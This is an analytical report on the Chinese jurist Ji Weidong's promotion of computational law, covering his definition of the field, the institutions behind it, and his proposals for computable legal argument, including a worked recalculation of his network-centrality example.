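# Ji Weidong and the promotion of computational law in China

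## What does Ji Weidong mean by computational law?

Computational law (计算法学) is the study of law using formal logic, statistics and computing. American researchers began writing about computers and legal reasoning in the 1970s, and much of the work since then has had fairly narrow aims, such as writing a program that applies a tax rule or building a model that predicts how a court will decide. Ji Weidong (季卫东), a Chinese sociologist of law, uses the term more broadly. He treats computational law as a discipline in its own right that includes the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). He also wants it to address which value should prevail when two conflict, a problem that looks badly suited to calculation.

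Ji graduated in law from Peking University in 1983, then earned a master's degree (1987) and a doctorate (1993) at Kyoto University in Japan. He was a professor at Kobe University from 1996 to 2008 and then dean of the law school at Shanghai Jiao Tong University (SJTU) until 2018. The earlier books listed in his SJTU profile deal with the rule of law, constitutionalism and legal procedure. He now also chairs the computational law branch of the China Computer Federation (CCF), the national learned society for computing, but he came to computational law as a jurist and asks legal questions about it.

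### Rules, precedents, code and data

The idea that a computer might do legal work is much older than Ji's interest in it. In *Legal Argumentation in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (人工智能时代的法律议论, 2019), he discusses some of the early programs, two of which make a good introduction to the field.

In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published a program that expressed part of the British Nationality Act in PROLOG, a programming language for logical inference. A much simplified rule of this kind would run:

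*x* is a citizen IF *x* was born in the United Kingdom AND, at that time, a parent of *x* was a citizen OR was settled there.

To find out whether someone is a citizen, the program starts from the conclusion that they are, looks up the conditions it depends on, and checks each one against another rule or the user's answers. If the conditions hold, the conclusion follows, and the chain of rules also serves as an explanation. Chau and Livermore (2024), in *Computational Legal Studies Comes of Age*, describe the result as a series of nested if-then statements. They point out that the method has trouble with the Act's phrase "good character", which different officials may apply differently and whose meaning may shift as case law develops. Someone other than the programmer therefore has to decide whether an applicant meets that condition, even though it can be written into the program.

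HYPO, which Kevin Ashley developed for American trade-secret law, works from precedents instead. It places each case along several "dimensions", which are legally relevant features that favour one side more or less strongly. One dimension is the number of outsiders to whom the owner had already disclosed the secret. The more there were, the weaker the owner's claim. Given a new dispute, the program retrieves past cases that share its features. According to Ji, it can also weight the differences in strength along each dimension to pick out the most similar cases. No rule fixes how many disclosures are too many, so the answer has to come from comparison with earlier cases.

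Researchers now often draw the main distinction between law-as-code and law-as-data instead. Law-as-code means translating the law into instructions that a machine can execute. Chau and Livermore give the example of the Korean Building Act, which researchers turned into executable form to check building permit applications. Law-as-data means treating legal texts as something to measure. In 2016, for instance, Bryan and Ringsmuth scored the tone of US Supreme Court dissents and found that more negative language went with more media coverage, a pattern not written into the law.

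Chau and Livermore rightly list Ashley among the code researchers. HYPO belongs under code, as the nationality program does, because people must describe each case in symbols before HYPO can compare cases. Shen Weixing, dean of the law school at Tsinghua University when he wrote *Why Computational Law?* (为什么是计算法学？, 2022), matches codified law with symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit rules, and case law with connectionist AI, which learns from examples through neural networks. HYPO does not fit this pairing, because it is a symbolic system for case law. Yu Chengfeng (2024), in *A New Paradigm of Legal AI* (法律人工智能新范式), draws a better distinction, between reasoning from rules and reasoning from data, whatever the legal tradition.

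### Ji's map of the field

Ji gives his own account of the field's scope in *The domain of computational law* (2022). He starts from the political problem of restricting the arbitrariness of power. He reduces the various mechanisms jurists have designed for this purpose to two basic ideas, which he calls "rule-based reasoning and the calculation of concepts" and "science-based experimentation and the institution of calculus".

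Ji's earlier article, from 2019, helps explain at least part of this compressed wording. There, the "calculation of concepts" (概念计算) is the classic legal syllogism. The legal rule is the major premise, the facts as the judge finds them are the minor premise, and the decision follows by deduction. If deduction alone yields a single correct answer, the decision has the same legitimacy as the law itself. Calculation then restrains power because it leaves the judge no choice that personal preferences could influence.

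When the same rule and the same facts support more than one conclusion, a decision needs another source of legitimacy. In 2019 Ji looked for it in agreement under fair procedure, which he called a "calculus of consent", a phrase he took from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. The "institution of calculus" of 2022 is paired with scientific experiment, which suggests that it is a different idea. It may be closer to his remark in 2019 that both the sociology of law and law and economics use scientific methods to analyse the subjective factors in legal judgment, in order to make results more consistent and predictable. On that reading, measurement restrains power by exposing how it is used, for example when a judge decides like cases differently.

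The history in the 2022 article centres on "legal mathematics", which Ji says emerged during modernisation and prepared the way for computational law in the age of information technology. Leibniz may be one source of the idea, since Ji had invoked his mathematical art of combining arguments in 2019. The legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt (2023) cites the article for the assumptions behind the term, in a note on China's smart courts, the programme for digitising courts and adding AI tools to them. "Legal mathematics" implies more than the field needs, since one can encode a statute or run a regression on judgments without supposing that law has an underlying mathematical structure.

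Ji divides computational law into five components and names the typical methods of each. A single example, invented for this report, makes them easier to tell apart. Suppose a city's courts hear thousands of disputes over rental deposits, and the law requires a landlord to return the deposit unless the tenant has caused damage beyond ordinary wear.

Ji associates jurimetrics with statistics and predictive models, which produce estimates from a table of decided cases. For example, a researcher might code 1,000 judgments by whether the landlord had dated photographs of the flat. If landlords won 300 of the 400 cases with photographs and 150 of the 600 without, the estimated chance of winning is 75% with photographs and 25% without. These estimates help a landlord decide whether to sue, but they do not give the judge a reason to decide either way. They also do not show that the photographs made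 the difference, since careful landlords may also have better cases.

The computerisation of legal reasoning means expert systems like the nationality program. They take encoded rules and the facts of one dispute, and produce a conclusion with its derivation. For example, a system might conclude that a landlord owes the deposit because the lease has ended and the tenant caused no damage beyond ordinary wear. The term "ordinary wear" raises the same difficulty as "good character" did.

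Ji's legal informatics involves big-data mining and machine learning. The raw material is now the full text of perhaps 50,000 judgments, and nobody has to decide beforehand that photographs are worth coding. An algorithm might sort the disputes into groups that turn out to concern pets, smoke and unpaid bills, or learn to predict the winner from the wording of the claim. Chau and Livermore survey existing research of both kinds. Legal informatics differs only slightly from jurimetrics, mainly in whether the researcher or the algorithm picks the variables.

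Legal network structure covers graphs and matrix computation. The input is a set of links, such as citations between judgments, and the output measures each point's position in the network. If judgments B, C and D all cite A, and D also cites B, the citations can be written as a matrix with a 1 in row *i* and column *j* whenever judgment *i* cites judgment *j*. Adding up each column gives A a score of 3, B a score of 1, and C and D scores of 0. These scores are a simple form of centrality, a measure of how well connected a point in a network is. Ji had already pointed to a large real example, in which James Fowler and colleagues built such a network from 26,681 American federal decisions issued between 1791 and 2005 and checked the resulting ranking against common sense and other indicators.

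The remaining area is AI governance, in which Ji includes data ethics and algorithmic justice. Its input is a computing system and the system's effects on people, and its output is a norm or a decision about the system. Suppose the courts adopt the prediction tool, and an audit of tenants who later won their cases finds that the tool had predicted defeat for 30% of them in one poor district and 10% elsewhere. Measuring that gap is a matter of statistics, but whether it is unjust and whether the courts must stop using the tool are questions of law and ethics.

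In *The domain of computational law*, Ji stresses that these components intersect and complement one another, and the example partly supports him. Text mining can extract the citations that a network needs, and statistics on past cases can suggest how judges will read a vague condition in an expert system. AI governance fits less easily because it applies law to computing, while the other four use computing in legal work. A scholar could be very good at one and have no skill in the other. The best reason for keeping them together is that whoever brings a predictive tool into a courtroom should answer for what it does there. This reason is sound, but it concerns responsibility more than method.

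Ji ends the article by calling for a "meta-algorithm for value ranking and value function". A value function is a formula that scores the values at stake in a case so that they can be weighed against each other. A meta-algorithm would work one level higher and determine which value takes priority. In the deposit case, certainty of contract may favour the landlord while protection of the weaker party favours the tenant, and none of the five components, as they stand, can determine which should count for more. Ji had said in 2019 that computers can apply rules and find similar cases, but cannot make value judgments or decide the order in which valid norms apply. His proposed approach to this problem belongs to his theory of legal argumentation.

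### Other definitions and other names

Stanford Law School uses the term much more narrowly than Ji does. It defines computational law as the branch of legal informatics that deals with the automation of legal reasoning, and its main application is compliance. The standard example is TurboTax, which computes a user's tax obligations from the figures the user supplies. Ji instead treats legal informatics as one part of computational law, and what he calls computerised legal reasoning corresponds roughly to Stanford's entire field. The difference is one of terminology.

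The leading Chinese alternative comes from Shen Weixing and Liu Yun of Tsinghua University, in *A New Paradigm of Legal Research* (法学研究新范式, 2020). They give computing three roles in legal study: an object that raises legal questions, a method for analysing legal data, and a technology for building legal tools. Their scheme covers most of Ji's components but groups them differently. Jurimetrics, legal informatics and network analysis are methods, expert systems are technology, and AI governance falls under computing as an object.

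Shen and Liu want the discipline to overcome the fragmentation of "law plus information technology", whereas Ji wants it to restrain arbitrary power. They also expect computing space to be governed less by authoritative legal norms and more by many parties. The last task Ji sets, ranking values, has no counterpart in their definition and is the most contestable part of his programme.

Shen has also given the fullest defence of the name. In *Why Computational Law?*, he argues that if scholars name a field after its object, they will need a new name for every new technology, first internet law, then data law, then AI law, and perhaps blockchain law. Each new name would not cover the older subjects, whereas a name taken from the method, as in computational linguistics or computational biology, would cover them all. His point about endless renaming is good, but his solution does not quite fit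 the field's contents, since much of internet law is ordinary legal interpretation and involves no computational method. Ji's inclusion of AI governance in computational law has the same weakness.

Chinese scholars also disagree about whether quantitative legal research belongs to computational law. Zhang Zhiwei and Ma Jiayu (2023), in *Computationalism* (计算主义), say that it does. Qu Maohui and Zheng Jianfeng (2025), in an article on the empirical study of quantitative legal phenomena, in effect argue that intelligent technology is only a tool of such research, which should not be named after it. They prefer 数量法学, roughly "quantitative law", and would also use it to replace the usual Chinese word for jurimetrics, because that word is easily confused with the law of weights and measures. The choice of name would not change the work of a researcher who counts judgments. Que Zibing (2023), in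 *Systematic reflections and future perspectives on computational law science*, rightly said that the field still needed more consensus.

"Digital law" (数字法学) is a bigger rival. In *The Foundation and Expansion of Digital Law Research in China*, Song Baozhen and Zhao Qiang (2024) survey work published under this label from 2018 to 2023 and find it in nearly every branch of law: property in data, personal information, online fraud, platform monopolies, digital currency and smart courts. They treat computational law as one of its topics. They report that an official opinion on legal education recognises digital law as an emerging discipline but doesn't settle how it relates to law as a whole. Computational law has had some official favour too. According to Shen, a senior education ministry official named it in 2020 among the new fields that combine the humanities and sciences.

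Digital law's success has drawn harsh criticism. Song and Zhao report the charge that the field is an "academic bubble" in which writers attach technical terms to law and neglect its basic concepts. Sun Jianwei (2026), in an article on how law journals should respond to digital law, notes that the field is still often accused of being anti-intellectual and built on imagined problems. These criticisms are strongest against work that merely relabels a familiar legal question, and weaker against an expert system or a citation network, which others can run and check.

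Ji does not seem to mind which label is used. Shanghai Jiao Tong University lists digital law among his research interests, and in 2024 he published an edited volume titled *Computational Law and Data Ethics*. The two fields differ in substance, however. Ji's computational law depends, at least in part, on the belief that legal reasoning is computable, while a digital lawyer can work on data ownership without holding that belief or computing anything. By 2022, Ji had extended the belief to values.

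## Which organisations have carried the field, and what was Ji's part?

Tsinghua University in Beijing began organising the field of computational law before Ji did. Its law school started holding computational law forums in 2018, while Ji's most prominent role in the field, as chair of the CCF branch, began in 2021 at the earliest. Ji was already working on AI and the courts in Shanghai during those years, but mainly as a sociologist of law.

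### Tsinghua's forums

Tsinghua held its first Computational Law Forum on 15 December 2018. Tsinghua Law School (2018), the organiser, claimed it was the first in mainland China. On the same day the university opened an Institute for Studies on Artificial Intelligence and Law, which the law school runs with the computer science, software and social science departments.

A vice-president of the Supreme People's Court and a deputy head of the national prosecution service gave keynote speeches, and Alibaba, Huawei, Baidu and IBM sent panellists. The officials wanted fairly practical things from the new field. The judge, Zhang Shuyuan, hoped Tsinghua would act as a think tank and help build the smart courts. Xu Xianming, who chaired a council on legal education at the Ministry of Education, hoped it would lead a reform of legal education. Neither aim strictly requires a separate discipline, but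 both help explain why a law school would want to announce one. Tsinghua's account of the day mentions neither Ji nor SJTU. It names only some participants, so he may have attended, but there is no sign that he helped start the series.

SJTU's law school became involved a year later, at the second forum on 21 and 22 September 2019. More than 200 people attended, and six law schools launched a China Alliance for the Development of Computational Law. According to Tsinghua Law School (2019), the members besides SJTU and Tsinghua were the law schools of Southeast University, Sichuan University, Huazhong University of Science and Technology, and Southwest University of Political Science and Law. Ji was no longer dean, and the announcement does not name him, so one can't simply credit him with SJTU's decision to join. Tsinghua called the alliance a landmark for the discipline, which was generous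 because its members had so far agreed only to cooperate on training, research, international exchange and "social service".

The programme of the second forum also gives a good idea of what people were doing under the name of computational law. Four panels dealt with data governance, internet platforms, rules for AI and the legal supervision of new technology. A fifth covered legal big data and quantitative analysis, and a closing session discussed computational law as an emerging discipline. Only the fifth panel was clearly about using computation to study law. In one of the keynotes, Zhang Xinbao of Renmin University asked whether Chinese civil law treats personal information as a right or merely as an interest, which a lawyer would answer by interpreting the statute rather than by computation.

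Du Qian, president of the Hangzhou Internet Court, addressed the subject more directly. She told the forum that intelligent courts were still at an early stage and that AI products for judges were of poor quality because regular standards were hard to find in judicial decisions. She wanted a complete map of legal knowledge, better algorithms and people trained in both law and AI. Her criticism is a useful check on the more celebratory speeches because she ran one of the courts these products were meant to serve.

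Tsinghua continued the series. Its law school's *Academic Activities* page carries calls for a fourth forum in September 2021 and a fifth in October 2022. The school's *Call for Papers* (2022) gives the fifth forum's theme as "Rule of Law in Digital Transformation", which is broad enough to cover almost anything others would call digital law.

### The China Computer Federation's branch

The CCF gave computational law an institutional base outside the law schools. Peking University describes the federation as China's leading computing organisation, founded in 1962, with 100,000 paid members and no government funding. Its executive board resolved in 2021 to set up a Computational Law Branch, and in August the federation invited applications for initial executive members. On 14 September, CCF (2021) announced that the preparatory team had settled on a list of 109. The branch was to elect its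 leadership at its founding meeting, set for 29 October.

A list of 109 people before the first meeting is a sign of real interest, but it is weaker evidence of how many do research in the field, because joining a new branch is easy.

The notice does not mention Ji either, so it is unclear whether he proposed the branch or agreed to lead something that others had planned. His SJTU profile names him as the branch's chair and lists a book he published in 2025, so he appears to have kept the post until at least that year. The secretary-general, Lin Xifen, is also from SJTU's law school, where he is an associate dean and works on criminal procedure and wrongful convictions. CityUHK's page for a June 2026 conference, *The Study of Chinese Law in the Age of AI*, still lists him as secretary-general. Tsinghua had the earlier forums, but jurists from SJTU's law school hold two of the main posts in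 the computing society's branch, which gives SJTU a strong position in the national society. This is probably Ji's largest organisational contribution to the field.

The branch has held annual meetings, although the public record of them is thin. The first took place in Chengdu in November 2022, according to the CV of Jiang Cong, a doctoral student at Peking University who attended. The third was in Weihai, on the Shandong coast, on 13 and 14 October 2024, so the second presumably fell in 2023. Nanchang University's *法学院张恩典副教授应邀参加 CCF中国计算法学研讨会暨第三届学术年会* (2024), a news item about one of its law professors, gives the themes of the four sessions at Weihai:

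- reliable computing and causal inference in computational law
- AI governance and the modernisation of state governance
- generative AI and the future of the rule of law
- data governance and privacy protection

The first theme is about method. Causal inference is the problem that came up with the landlords' photographs in the rental-deposit example. The other three, judging by their titles, belong mostly to what Ji calls AI governance. The balance at Weihai was much like that at Tsinghua's second forum, although a computing society might have been expected to favour the technical side of the field.

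Some of the technical work is published elsewhere. Jiang, who studied computer science alongside law, published a paper at the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law in 2023 on getting large language models to predict judgments by reasoning through a legal syllogism. Another of his papers, on models that predict criminal charges, appeared in the proceedings of a large conference on language processing. One CV is a small sample, but it is consistent with the branch bringing people together while researchers submit their systems to computing conferences for review.

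The branch also does not give computational law official recognition as a discipline. A learned society that runs without government money can set up a branch on any subject its board likes, and the state need not open degrees or fund posts in that subject. The official opinion that Song and Zhao cite recognises digital law, not computational law. Academic writers have tended to describe computational law as unfinished. In *重访计算社会科学*, a review of computational social science, Yan Yu, Fang Lumin and Meng Tianguang (2022) count it among China's new interdisciplinary fields and call for faster work on building these fields into disciplines. A year later Que, writing from Tsinghua's own law school, said the field still had to create a system of knowledge, develop research tools and train people, among other things.

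### Ji's base in Shanghai

Much of Ji's contribution came through research on the courts. His 2019 article on legal argumentation was part of a major project of the National Social Science Fund, number 17ZDA130, on big data and the modernisation of the "trial system and trial capability". A note on the article's first page lists its readers as Qin Yulin, a visiting professor at the law school, and the doctoral students Xiao Mengli, Lin Haozhou, Chen Zhaoxin and Xu Tianxi. The note is evidence of a circle of colleagues around the project, though it does not show that they had a laboratory that builds software.

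The project's title uses the courts' own vocabulary. Cui Yadong (2017), then president of the Shanghai High People's Court, used the same phrase about modernising trials in *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative* to describe what Shanghai's courts hoped to gain from AI. He wrote in October 2017, more than a year before Tsinghua's first forum, that these courts were already working to combine AI with judicial practice. Ji later attributed the courts' interest to a surge in lawsuits and a wish to unify the legal system. Chinese courts thus had their own reasons to buy technology and did not depend on a new discipline to provide it. Ji's profile lists books and offices but no system that a court has put into use, so it would be a mistake to credit his programme with the smart courts.

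Ji holds several other posts in Shanghai. He is president of SJTU's China Institute for Socio-Legal Studies, where he was based when he edited a journal issue on AI in 2020, and he directs the university's Center for AI Governance and Law. Judging by their names, the institute covers the sociology of law and the centre covers the part of computational law that deals with regulating AI. He is also a consultant to the expert committee of Shanghai's national pilot zone for AI innovation and development. This post gives him a channel to the city's AI policymakers, though his title alone is poor evidence that he influences them.

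SJTU also has a Center for Computational Law and AI Ethics, with Lin as its executive director. An experiment he was due to present at the Hong Kong conference in June 2026 gives some idea of the research around it. In the experiment, 165 participants decided several dangerous-driving cases, some with AI assistance and some without, and only some participants were subject to judicial accountability. According to Lin's abstract, published by CityUHK, participants relied significantly on the AI under the pressure of handling cases, and accountability only partly reduced this reliance. The subjects are called both "participants" and "judges" in the abstract. If they were students playing judges, the finding would carry less weight for real courts, where judges have years of experience and careers to protect. Even so, computational law ought to produce studies like this, because they measure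 how a tool affects the person using it.

### A journal issue, two books and a short course

Ji is the founding editor of the *Asian Journal of Law and Society*, and in 2020 he used an issue of the journal to bring together research on law and AI in Asia. Ji (2020) describes the issue's origins in *Editorial*. In November 2018 he asked Håkan Hydén, a sociologist of law at Lund University in Sweden, to co-chair a symposium on big data, AI and the courts. They held it in June 2019 at a conference of the Oñati institute for the sociology of law. Most of the Chinese speakers could not attend because of visa and other problems. Ji met Shozo Ota of the University of Tokyo there, and they arranged another session in Osaka that December on how AI could help judges, lawyers and litigants.

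The editorial describes nine papers, including one by Ji himself. Three are general or comparative, one is about Japan and five are about China. China came to the subject late compared with Japan, which Katsumi Nitta and Ken Satoh cover in their paper. Japan included legal expert systems in a national computing project that began in 1982, and has held a regular workshop on legal informatics since 2007 and a contest since 2014.

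Several of the Chinese papers concern fairly concrete problems. Zuo Weimin and Wang Chanyuan warn that a large official collection of judgments is not automatically good data. If courts publish some kinds of case less often than others, collecting more of the published ones will not remove the bias. Zuo and Wang also want researchers to use smaller sample surveys. Yang Li and colleagues weight cases by difficulty to estimate how many a judge can reasonably handle in a year, which helps in deciding how many judges a court needs. Jin Yaohui and He Hao propose a framework for extracting information from case files and making the logic behind an AI system's output easier to follow. Their paper is the closest to a working system because it starts from speech recognition, text processing and image classification in some local courts.

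All of this would fit easily within the map of computational law that Ji published in 2022, but the editorial never uses the term and presents the issue as sociology of law applied to big data and AI. Ji seems to have had the research interests first and made the label central to his work later, after Tsinghua had brought it into use.

In 2024 the Commercial Press published *Computational Law and Data Ethics*, which Ji edited, and a second edited volume, *Information and Legal Reasoning in AIoT* (the combination of AI with networked devices). The titles match two of his long-standing concerns, the governance of technology and the structure of legal reasoning. They also show that the label "computational law" has reached a major academic publisher, a modest sign that the field is established.

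Teaching is harder to trace to him. SJTU offers a course called "Computational Law Studies" (计算法学), but the School of Foreign Languages runs it and Guan Xinchao teaches it. It carries half a credit and belongs to a "micro-degree" in language data science. The syllabus has four two-hour units. Students compare the length of words and sentences in legal texts, use data to distinguish two Chinese terms for copyright, examine whether a text is a new translation or a plagiarised one, and study collections of court rulings and judgments. They need no training in law or programming to enrol.

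The course is a sensible introduction to text analysis and overlaps with what Ji calls legal informatics, but it doesn't cover expert systems, citation networks or the ranking of values. At Tsinghua's forum in 2019, William Treanor, then dean of Georgetown's law school, recommended including technology courses in the curriculum and having law students work with technical experts. Eight hours of corpus analysis for language students falls short of both recommendations. Neither Ji's profile nor Lin's biography mentions a degree in computational law at SJTU's law school.

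## How does Ji propose to make legal argument computable?

Ji's most detailed proposal for the field, in his 2019 article on legal argumentation, describes how computers might help with disputes in which the parties disagree about values as well as facts and rules. It combines a protocol for exchanging arguments, a catalogue of the maxims lawyers argue from, a formula for weighing values, and a network that supplies the weights. Ji reports no working program of his own, and some parts of the design are much closer to completion than others.

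### Interpretation and argumentation

Ji uses "legal interpretation" (法律解释) to mean working out what a rule means and applying it to the facts, ideally by deduction. Legal argumentation (法律议论) is the open exchange of claims, reasons and objections through which parties and judges reach a decision. In the rental-deposit dispute, a judge can deduce that the lease has ended from the date on it. But the landlord and the tenant have to argue about whether a burn mark on the kitchen worktop counts as ordinary wear.

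Ji takes four features of argumentation from the Japanese legal philosopher Tatsuo Inoue. People need to justify a claim only if someone disputes it, and only to those who do. Anyone who disagrees must give a reason. Both sides may rely on ideas they already share. An argument can therefore succeed without agreement on first principles, and Ji treats the absence of further objections as the sign that it has succeeded. This is a demanding standard for a court, because the losing side usually still objects when the judge decides the case.

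Ji accepts that deduction is easier to program than argumentation, but he thinks argumentation could also be programmed, at least in part, because value judgments are not entirely subjective. People's preferences differ, but they can state the standards they judge by, arrange those standards in a structure, and criticise the structure. This seems right. But arranging values in a structure falls well short of ranking them, and most of the problems in Ji's proposal come from trying to derive a ranking from the structure.

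### A protocol for disputes

Ji first gives arguments a regular form, using a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Each step of an argument has a claim, the facts behind it, a reason that connects the facts to the claim, support for that reason, and a possible rebuttal. Another variable records how strongly the argument supports the claim. For example, a tenant might argue that the landlord must return the deposit (claim) because the flat is undamaged (facts) and the statute (support) requires landlords to return deposits on undamaged flats (reason). The landlord might reply that the worktop has a burn mark (rebuttal).

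Ji then lists seven moves that the parties can make with such arguments: make a claim, concede, deny, cite a rule, present an argument, present a rebuttal, and withdraw a claim. He also wants rules that share out speaking time and the burden of proof fairly.

Ji's model is the work of Thomas Gordon, a computer scientist at a German research centre, who had a program of this kind running in the early 1990s. *The Pleadings Game* (Gordon 1993) illustrates it with two lenders, Smith and Jones, who have both financed the same oil tanker. The borrower defaults, and the lenders disagree about who gets paid first. Smith says he secured his claim by taking possession of the ship, as a state commercial code allows. Jones denies that a ship falls under that part of the code and cites a federal statute under which a claim can be secured only by filing a document. Smith answers that the code is newer,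 and a newer law takes priority over an older one. Jones replies that federal law takes priority over state law regardless of which is newer.

The parties have now moved from arguing about the ship to arguing about which rule takes priority, and then about which principle should decide that priority. Gordon lets them do this at any level, because his program treats a principle of priority as another rule that a party can challenge. The program also limits what they can argue. For example, a party may not deny something that follows from their own claims, and a party who concedes that a rule is valid must accept it in every case that meets its conditions. Play ends when no relevant statement remains unanswered.

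At that point the program has listed the issues the parties still dispute, for a court to decide. This is useful, and it is the most solid part of Ji's proposal because someone has built it and tried it on examples from commercial law. But the program makes only the conduct of an argument computable, not its outcome. Since such a program exists, Ji's complaint that research on judicial AI has paid too little attention to argumentation also seems somewhat overstated.

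### From maxims to meta-rules

To go further, a computer needs a way to determine which rule or value takes priority. Ji calls a rule that sets this priority a meta-rule, and he looks for meta-rules in the background knowledge lawyers bring to a case. His main example is good faith, one of the general clauses of civil law. He follows the Japanese jurist Hayato Hirata in sorting the relevant knowledge into four groups: higher legal values, the content of good faith itself, the purposes and interests a court has to balance, and legal maxims.

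Ji draws on the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller for the higher values. Fuller held that law should be general, public, not retroactive, clear, free of contradiction, possible to obey, stable, and binding on the government that makes it. Ji reads these eight standards as a kind of natural law of procedure. He thinks their common purpose is to exclude arbitrary decisions, and he later gave computational law as a whole the same purpose.

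The maxims come from the German jurist Gerhard Struck, who published a catalogue of 64 legal topics (法律论题) in 1971. Topics are short accepted statements from which legal arguments start. Struck's include "hear the other side", "no one may judge their own case", "in doubt, divide equally", and "no one has a duty to do the impossible". Others are single words, such as "balance" and "interest". Ji would have a computer search the catalogue during an argument, much as a lawyer runs through familiar arguments.

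Ji also suggests that the 64 topics are basically Fuller's eight standards in concrete form, which is hard to accept. In a footnote he gives examples of which topics belong under which standard, but the topic numbers he lists cover 26 of the 64. Some placements are loose, such as "silence creates no obligation" under publicity. Many of the remaining topics have little to do with procedure. The rule that an owner bears the loss from an accident, for example, is a choice about who should pay, and a legal system could make the opposite choice and still satisfy all eight of Fuller's standards.

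Ji admits that the catalogue is untidy, incomplete and a subjective hypothesis. For example, it includes Smith's argument that a later law repeals an earlier one, which is Struck's first topic, but not Jones's argument that a higher law prevails over a lower one. Adding Jones's argument would be easy, but the program would then contain two conflicting topics and still need a basis for choosing between them.

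Ji's best example of such reasons concerns estoppel, the principle that people may not go back on earlier statements that others have relied on. He takes five meta-rules from the Japanese proceduralist Teiichiro Nakano:

1. Apply estoppel if going back on the statement would cost the person who relied on it more than keeping to it would cost the person who made it.
2. Apply it less strictly if the legal relationship calls for attention to the actual circumstances more than to the balance between the parties.
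3. There is good reason to apply it if the person who relied on the statement would otherwise probably have no legal remedy.
4. The longer the earlier conduct lasted, the stronger the case for applying it.
5. Even if applying it would be very costly for the person who changed course, favour the other side if that person had an improper purpose or was seriously at fault.

Suppose a landlord promises to renew a lease and then refuses, after the tenant has turned down another flat. If the refusal costs the tenant 3,000 yuan and keeping the promise would cost the landlord 1,000, a program can apply the first meta-rule by comparing the two amounts. The others are harder for a program to apply. The second and fourth indicate which side a consideration favors but not how strongly, so a program cannot tell whether six months of assurances outweigh a special need to look at the circumstances. Someone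 has to supply weights before a program can combine the five meta-rules.

### Hirata's value function

Ji's next step is a value function, which is meant to supply them. He called for a function of this kind again in 2022. He adopts a version that Hirata began developing in 2006 with help from a mathematician. Hirata treats a legal value judgment as a function of two variables, the lawyer and the legal environment. The function works through "operators", the principles that express the basic values of a type of trial. The four operators for civil trials are fairness, impartiality, speed and economy. Each produces a score, and the function combines the scores. If the scores conflict, the function also needs an order of priority.

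The choice of weights can change which procedure scores higher overall, as an invented example shows. Suppose a court can decide a deposit dispute after a full hearing or on written submissions alone. On a scale of ten, the hearing scores 9 for fairness, 9 for impartiality, 3 for speed and 3 for economy. The written procedure scores 6, 8, 9 and 9 on the same criteria. With equal weights, the written procedure wins by 8.0 to 6.0. With the same scores but weights of 0.6 for fairness, 0.2 for impartiality, and 0.1 each for speed and economy, the hearing wins by 7.8 to 7.0.

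The four operators also fit this choice of procedure better than they fit the dispute itself. Speed and economy are reasons to choose one trial procedure over another, but they have little bearing on whether certainty of contract should yield to protection of the weaker party, the sort of conflict a judge must resolve to decide who gets the money.

Hirata has also written about mediation in the Japanese courts. In *Balance of Various Values in the Conciliation*, he lists eleven values, including justice, equity, efficiency and a spirit of harmony. He concludes that the balance between them matters most, but he uses no formula and assigns the values no weights.

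Ji mentions several quite different sources for the weights. One is a method developed by Thomas Saaty, an expert in operations research at the University of Pittsburgh, in which people compare values two at a time. If a panel of judges holds that fairness matters three times as much as speed, and speed twice as much as economy, the weights are in the ratio 6 to 2 to 1. The method can also detect inconsistency, for instance if the same judges say fairness matters only four times as much as economy. This is a sensible way to make a panel's priorities explicit, but a different panel may have different priorities.

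Another source is frequency. Ji suggests counting how often a principle appears in legal arguments, judgments, the mass media and online opinion, and he compares this to PageRank, the Google algorithm that ranks web pages. PageRank uses only the links between pages, though Ji says it converts the value of links into click rates. The textbook chapter *Measures and Metrics* explains that a page's score depends on the scores of the pages that link to it, each divided by the number of links on the linking page.

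A bigger problem is that, in the same article, Ji gives a good reason to distrust media counts. Discussing how courts and regulators handle risk, he notes that people overrate dramatic dangers and neglect duller but more serious ones. He prefers a scale like the one the American judge Stephen Breyer described, which converts small risks into "cigarette equivalents" so that regulators can rank them. Counting newspaper mentions would bring back the distortion that such a scale is supposed to remove.

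### A network of six topics

Ji gives a numerical example for only one method of weighting. He draws a network in which each point is a legal topic and each line is a connection between two topics, and proposes giving more weight to topics with higher centrality. The example has six unnamed topics, here called A to F. The connections, reconstructed from the matrices he prints, are A–C, B–C, C–D, C–E, D–E, D–F and E–F.

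The simplest measure is the number of links each topic has. For A to F, the counts are 1, 1, 4, 3, 3 and 2, so C ranks first. But this treats every link alike, and two of C's four links lead to A and B, which connect to nothing else. Ji therefore uses a method from the sociologist Phillip Bonacich, in which a link to a well-connected topic counts for more. Each topic's new score is the sum of its neighbours' old scores. F has links to D and E, which have three links each, so F scores 3 + 3 = 6. The new scores for A to F are 4, 4, 8, 9, 9 and 6, which puts C behind D and E.

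As Ji says, one round is not enough, because these scores are based on link counts that the method has just replaced. The step must be repeated until the proportions between the scores stop changing. Ji leaves out the later rounds and prints only the final values, which contain an error. The table compares his values with a recalculation made for this report, with the scores in each row divided by the largest one.

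| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link counts | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| After round 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| After round 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| After round 3 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Limit | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Ji's printed values | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

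The lead alternates between C and the pair D and E, and the gap shrinks. After ten rounds the gap is below one per cent, and in the limit all three are equal.

You can easily check this without running the rounds. Once the proportions have settled, another round must multiply every score by the same number, here 1 + √3, or about 2.732. C's neighbours add up to 0.366 + 0.366 + 1 + 1 = 2.732, so C's score must be 1. D's neighbours are C, E and F, which add up to 1 + 1 + 0.732 = 2.732, so D's score is also 1. F's neighbours add up to 2, which is 2.732 × 0.732, so F's score is 0.732. A's only neighbour has a score of 1, which is 2.732 × 0.366, so A's score is 0.366. If C's score were 0.89, the sums would no longer agree.

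The printed 0.89 equals 8/9, C's score after the first round, so an intermediate value seems to have ended up in the final table. The error doesn't affect the method, but it changes the ranking. In this example, repeated weighting raises D and E to C's level, so all three should tie for first, whereas Ji's table puts C third, behind D and E.

### Does a well-connected topic deserve more weight?

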